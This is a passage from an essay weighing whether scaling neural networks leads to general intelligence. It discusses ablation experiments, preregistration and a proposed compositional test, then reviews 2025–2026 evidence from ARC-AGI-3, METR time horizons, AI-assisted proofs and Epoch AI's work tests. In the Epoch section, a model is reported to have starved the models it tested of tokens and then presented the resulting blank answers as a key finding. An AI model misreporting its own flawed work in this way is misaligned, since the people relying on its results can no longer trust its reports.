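In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combines a network with a search through possible moves, both with and without the search. The full program was rated 5,185 and the network alone 3,055 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. At those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, it was rated close to the earlier version, with search, that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network had learned a great deal about Go, but the program's superhuman play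 depended on search.

Such results cannot be used to assign each part a fixed share of the success. Suppose a program scores 90 with both a network and search, 20 without search and 15 without the network. Removing search lowers the score by 70 points and removing the network lowers it by 75. These add up to more than the whole score because each part makes the other more useful.

A removal experiment also shows only what the tested system needs. Firestone thought he had found a difference between people and networks that would survive any fair test. Nine image networks had learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers who tested them blamed the networks' feedforward design, in which signals travel only from input to output. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in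 humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) concluded from its own study of visual reasoning that feedback connections might not be necessary. The brain has feedback and can do these tasks, but other systems may not need it.

For language models, the parts to remove include written reasoning, outside tools and saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers use strengths in one area to cover weaknesses in another. A model that looks up facts may seem to know them, and one that can read a whole codebase at once may seem to remember a project, even though it keeps nothing when the session ends.

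Taking away a tool can also create a new obstacle, as it would for a student doing long division without paper. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which suggested that they had not grasped the analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run a program. A good way to settle this would be to give the models a tool that only counts positions. If their scores recovered, counting was the obstacle. A complete programming language wouldn't settle it, because the program might solve the whole puzzle.

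Proof checkers deserve particular attention because they are logical systems. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 10,000 attempts and a checker picks out the valid proofs, the model will almost certainly succeed. Without the checker, a mathematician who took the model's first attempt would have a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof. The model still has to find the proof, but the checker makes the result reliable. If the model was also trained with a checker, removing the checker for the test will not undo what the model learned from it, so researchers would have to train a second model without one.

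If general intelligence required a search program and a proof checker as well as a network, the argument from composition would be only partly right. The network's learned concepts would be necessary, but combining more of them would not be enough.

### Saying beforehand what would count

Researchers who measure many things can nearly always find one that supports their claim. If a model has no real advantage, and each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of showing one by accident, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers can also choose the scoring rule, which can make the same improvement look sudden or gradual.

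Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration, a common practice in the social sciences in which researchers publish their design, hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. For claims about new abilities, they also recommend scoring results in several ways, including some that give partial credit.

Each side should also say how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose supporters of scaling give the next model an 80% chance of passing a test, and critics give it 20%. If the model passes, an undecided reader should multiply the odds in favor of the supporters by 80/20, or 4. If it fails, the reader should divide those odds by 4. If both sides had said 80%, the result would favor neither, however impressive it looked.

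The announcement has to cover methods as well as results. Otherwise the two sides may argue afterward about whether a successful change was a breakthrough, as they could with Constantin's forecast. They should settle borderline cases beforehand, such as whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling.

### A worked design

An experiment could apply all of this to logic gates and network weights, testing whether each supports new combinations and whether that ability improves with scale. It could not establish premise 4, because success in a small artificial world would be only another first step.

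The task is to transform rows of colored symbols. The researchers invent 20 operations, such as swapping the two ends or turning every red symbol blue. These can form 400 chains of two operations, 8,000 chains of three and 160,000 chains of four. The systems train on all the single operations, half the chains of two and a tenth of the chains of three. They must then carry out the remaining chains of two and a sample of the chains of four. The targets are 90% accuracy on these new chains and, separately, learning a new operation from ten examples and using it in a chain.

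Because the operations are invented, no system can have encountered them before. Every operation appears in several training pairs, sometimes first and sometimes second. The researchers leave out any test chain that a shorter one could replace, and they check with volunteers that the ten examples of each new operation suggest only one rule. Fifty other adults then learn the same new operations from the same examples, with paper and a time limit, and their scores provide the human standard. The machines may also write down intermediate results.

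The researchers build four systems to separate the effect of the component from the effect of how it learns. Two use gradient descent, one to train ordinary weights and the other to train logic gates. The other two make random changes and keep those that reduce errors, again with weights in one and gates in the other. Each system has its own team of people who want it to win, and all teams get the same examples, computation and working hours. The researchers run every system at five computation budgets, each four times the previous one, and repeat the tests without written intermediate results.

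Before the experiment starts, everyone agrees on what "improving" means. A system is improving if its errors on new chains fall by at least a quarter with each larger budget, and it has leveled off if they fall by less than 5% at each of the last two steps while it still makes mistakes on more than a tenth of the chains. Anything in between counts for neither side. They also agree on how to read the main results:

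| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Weights and gates both improve with gradient descent, but not with random changes | The way a system learns matters more than its components, so the failure of hand-written logic says little about networks |
| With gradient descent, weights improve and gates level off | Networks have an advantage that learning alone does not explain |
| With gradient descent, both level off | Adding parts stops helping with either component, as the comparison with logic suggests |
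| All four systems improve | Earlier logical systems may have lacked resources more than a good way to learn |

After the third budget, the teams and their critics publish forecasts for the last two. If a system's error rate has fallen from 40% to 24% and then to 14.4%, a supporter who expects the trend to continue would forecast 8.6% and 5.2%. A critic who expects the error rate to level off would have to specify the level.

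## What the evidence shows by the standard of a fair test

Nobody has run an experiment like that one on models of commercial size. The nearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from puzzles, long software tasks, mathematical and scientific research, and office work. A fair test needs an agreed measure, new material, comparable conditions for people and machines, a count of the resources used, experiments that remove parts of the system, and forecasts published in advance. No result from these two years meets all six requirements, and the results that come closest do not all support the same conclusion.

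### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to fit his definition of intelligence, so solving them depends on learning something new from very little experience. The ARC Prize foundation now runs the series. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of small colored grids, before and after some change, and has to make the same change to another grid. The second version has puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on its context. The third, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by playing.

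| Version | People | Earlier models | Later models | Cost of the later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | 98% for a panel | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | $11.64 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 60% for the average person, 100% for a panel | Under 5% at launch | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | $13.62 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 100% | Under 1% at launch | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | About $475 or $340 per game |

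ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for GPT-6 Astra from each of two harnesses, the programs that show the model the game and pass on its moves. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

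The jump from under 1% is partly due to the scoring rule. A level's score depends on the square of the ratio of actions people need to actions the model takes. If people need 20 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A tenfold gain in efficiency can therefore raise a score from 1% to 100%.

The comparison with people is unusually careful. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the baseline. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had predicted before the launch that people would still be more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Because that prediction failed, the result is more informative than a high score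 alone.

Astra's result meets the standard less well on the novelty of the material and the resources used. The scored games were not public, but developers had known the format since March and could practice on 25 public games, the kind of preparation that Chollet had warned about. The action count also leaves out the model's practice during training, which Chollet's formula would count as priors or experience. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each completed game, roughly a twentieth of what Astra's better run cost. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals.

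### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's "time horizon" and β controls how quickly success falls off. At t = h the chance is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty in human time. It is not the length of time for which the model runs.

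The tasks are mostly in software, and the horizon has grown quickly. It was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 figure, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no growth to a thirteenfold increase.

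Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. According to a METR analysis from March, there were about 230 tasks in total, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. When a model completes nearly all the available tasks, its horizon lies somewhere beyond them, and there is little data for estimating how far.

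Cotra's forecast is one of the few that a reader can check. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be around 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. She had extended the existing trend and added a little for a possible acceleration, so her mistake is evidence against the view that progress would level off that year. It doesn't show that scale was responsible, because she did not specify which methods developers would use.

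METR's newest measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

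Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons of this kind greatly overstate what models can do at work. At an 80% success rate, estimates that extend METR's results to newer models are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extension, which converts a model's score on a different index into a task length. But real work also involves unclear goals and missing context, which were rare in METR's earlier tasks, and this difference probably contributes to the gap.

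### What the proofs combined

Unsolved problems protect best against contamination, because nobody can put an unknown answer into the training data. When a model solves one, researchers can also ask which ideas it combined and whether anyone had combined them before.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On an ordinary square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. Another choice of distance does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each grid point has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Numbers with more such sums give more neighbors, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, or in symbols that the number of pairs is at most

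n^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero. The summary *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, but this factor keeps growing as a power of *n*, which Erdős had thought impossible.

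The square grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, a number system made up of numbers of the form a + bi. The model replaced it with much larger number systems from a class field tower, a sequence in which each system extends the one before. Igor Shafarevich and Evgeny Golod had proved in 1964 that some of these towers never end, in work unrelated to distances in a plane. Making a new connection between mainly existing ideas is compositional generalization at the level of research, and this result is some of the best evidence available for premise 2. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result that an AI had produced autonomously "that I find exciting in itself".

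The Navier–Stokes problem is about fluids, whose motion obeys

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* an outside force. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, while the term (u·∇)u, by which a fluid carries its own motion along, can concentrate them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this concentration can ever drive the speed to infinity in a finite time, which is called a blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave abnormally, but the prize version of the problem requires a smooth force, which OpenAI's proof uses. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had already simulated a fluid without viscosity whose flow inside a cylinder seemed to blow up.

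How much the model invented is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, reports that the company has denied all the allegations. The proof is correct either way, and it shows that models can carry out a very difficult plan. If the method did not come from mathematicians, the models also found the plan. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

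The famous problem in that title is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove this but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof after confirming that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it.

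This proof owes more to human direction than the unit distance result does. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion toward the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A number theorist told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, so mathematicians will need a long time to work out which of its ideas are new.

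These results show that models can sometimes do what the best mathematicians could not. They are less useful for estimating how often, because companies publish their successes and rarely count the problems their models failed to solve. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tried to measure the overall effect from public data. It found that by August discovery had accelerated sharply for security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for better solutions to optimization problems.

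### Inventing new methods

Companies can choose which proofs to publish, but a test with a set task also records failures. InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, measures whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published method's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

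InnovationEval used only one human method for comparison. Methods tend to be published because they worked, so most human researchers who tried to match this one would probably fail too. Still, other evidence is consistent with InnovationEval's result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in two case studies that agents make progress on tasks with easily checked results but cannot yet do open-ended research. After evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

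The laboratory tests of combination help explain this. Networks in those tests combined skills well when they had practiced combining skills of that kind, and reinforcement learning supplies the most practice where a program can check the answer. A program can check a proof or test code, but it may take years to judge whether a research direction is promising. Models may acquire that kind of judgment as developers find ways to reward it. They may already have some, since the unit distance disproof required choosing among many possible tools, most of which would not have worked.

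### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the output against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

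Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful person might make the same setup mistake but would probably ask why so many answers were blank.

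In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none of the six met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

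The test is demanding and harder to game than most, because the tasks come from real work and people grade the results. But "none of the tasks" sounds worse for the models than it is, for two reasons. First, Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and a test that drops the tasks models can do will tend to show that they can do none. Second, the standard is that of specialists in their own jobs. Most adults couldn't write a research article that Epoch would publish, and nobody would conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

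The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define general intelligence, but completed only 1.7% of the 240 real freelance jobs in the 2025 Remote Labor Index. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a definition between these two, which requires matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it, but notes that the definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

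### Few examples, lasting memory and physical work

The evidence on learning from few examples is mixed. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person, but Epoch found models weak at picking up patterns from examples. When Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a cluttered chart, while a designer produced a clean one. A player who guesses wrong in a game finds out at once because the move fails. Samples of a style show what others did, but the viewer has to infer what they avoided. Making a clear chart may also require a sense of what confuses readers, which a model has few ways to test.

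Models have hardly improved at learning after deployment by comparison, at least in the sense of changing their weights as they work. In ARC-AGI-3, performance depends heavily on memory even within one game. The same model at maximum effort scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep and 98.6% when OpenAI's system preserved its reasoning. Both methods keep text or internal state for later use, and neither changes the weights. None of these tests measures lasting learning on the job, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

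The results for physical tasks are older. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set robots 50 household jobs, such as clearing up a room, in a detailed simulation and supplied 10,000 human demonstrations for training, or 200 per job. The winning network earned 26% on a scale that gives credit for partly finished work. Robots have probably improved since then, but this was a poor score after far more demonstrations than a person would need. Whether it matters for the argument from composition depends on the definition of general intelligence. A definition based on matching people at cognitive tasks can leave out dexterity, but hardly the planning and understanding of objects that housework also requires.

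### Networks, tools and symbols

Many of the systems behind these results combine a network with programs that run code, search or check proofs. Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as networks. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this view, because they did better when they could write and run programs, and a code interpreter is a fully symbolic system. On this reading, companies that had promised to succeed by scaling networks quietly added the symbolic tools that networks lacked. Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

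A defender of networks can reply that the tools are old and were never intelligent by themselves. The change is that networks learned when a program would help, how to write it and how to interpret the result. ARC Prize gives an example from a separate run in which Astra could execute code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then one for the rules of combat, then one for the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. No programmer told it which tools the game required, whereas people had to write Cyc's specialized reasoning programs.

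Marcus's position still holds in one respect despite this reply. If a system works reliably only when an interpreter carries out the steps, it needs the interpreter, regardless of who wrote the program. Finding out whether it does requires testing the system without tools.

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to such an experiment. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined neural networks with a proof checker and a symbolic geometry program. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard, scoring 35 out of 42 with models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said that its model had no tools, and Google's worked in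 natural language throughout. The problems and models differed between the two years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, but it shows that they were no longer required for performance at this level.

On ARC-AGI-3, too, a hybrid system did well first, and a network then did well with less help. In July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. Its language model could call on an executable model of the game, a program that predicts the effect of each action and that the system had tried to prove wrong. Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games without a code interpreter. It still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", though OpenAI's features were helping it keep track of the game.

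Astra still used symbols. Its notes described the games as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two numbered mechanisms in order. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for a network that implements a symbol system, and this looks like a partial case. If notes of this kind make a system a hybrid, then Marcus and the defenders of networks agree about what the system does. They still disagree about whether people have to build the symbolic part, and Astra is evidence for the defenders' view that people don't.

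Researchers can also test what a network can do without written notes or reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested a range of models this way, using 43 sets of questions and a version of METR's method. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks with many dependent steps. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of questions, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so the researchers need harder questions to measure it properly.

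This supports premise 3 more directly than tests with tools do, since the improvement must lie within the network. But minutes are much shorter than the many hours of METR's software tasks. Even allowing for the different kinds of question, most of what current models achieve on long tasks seems to depend on writing things down, running programs and checking the results. People also rely on paper and computers, so this dependence doesn't rule out calling the whole system intelligent, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the system's success to combined concepts inside the network.

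In mathematics, the most important tool is the proof checker. Mathematicians did not need one to accept the unit distance disproof, because they could read and verify the argument themselves. Nobody could do that with the 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so without a checker no one would have reason to trust it. A checker can also help during the search for a proof, by rejecting a faulty step before the model builds on it.

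Developers now train their models on many problems whose answers a program can check, so part of the skill of the models that won gold without tools may come from symbolic programs that rewarded correct answers during training. No developer has published a comparison with a similar model trained at that scale without such programs, which would show how much they contributed.
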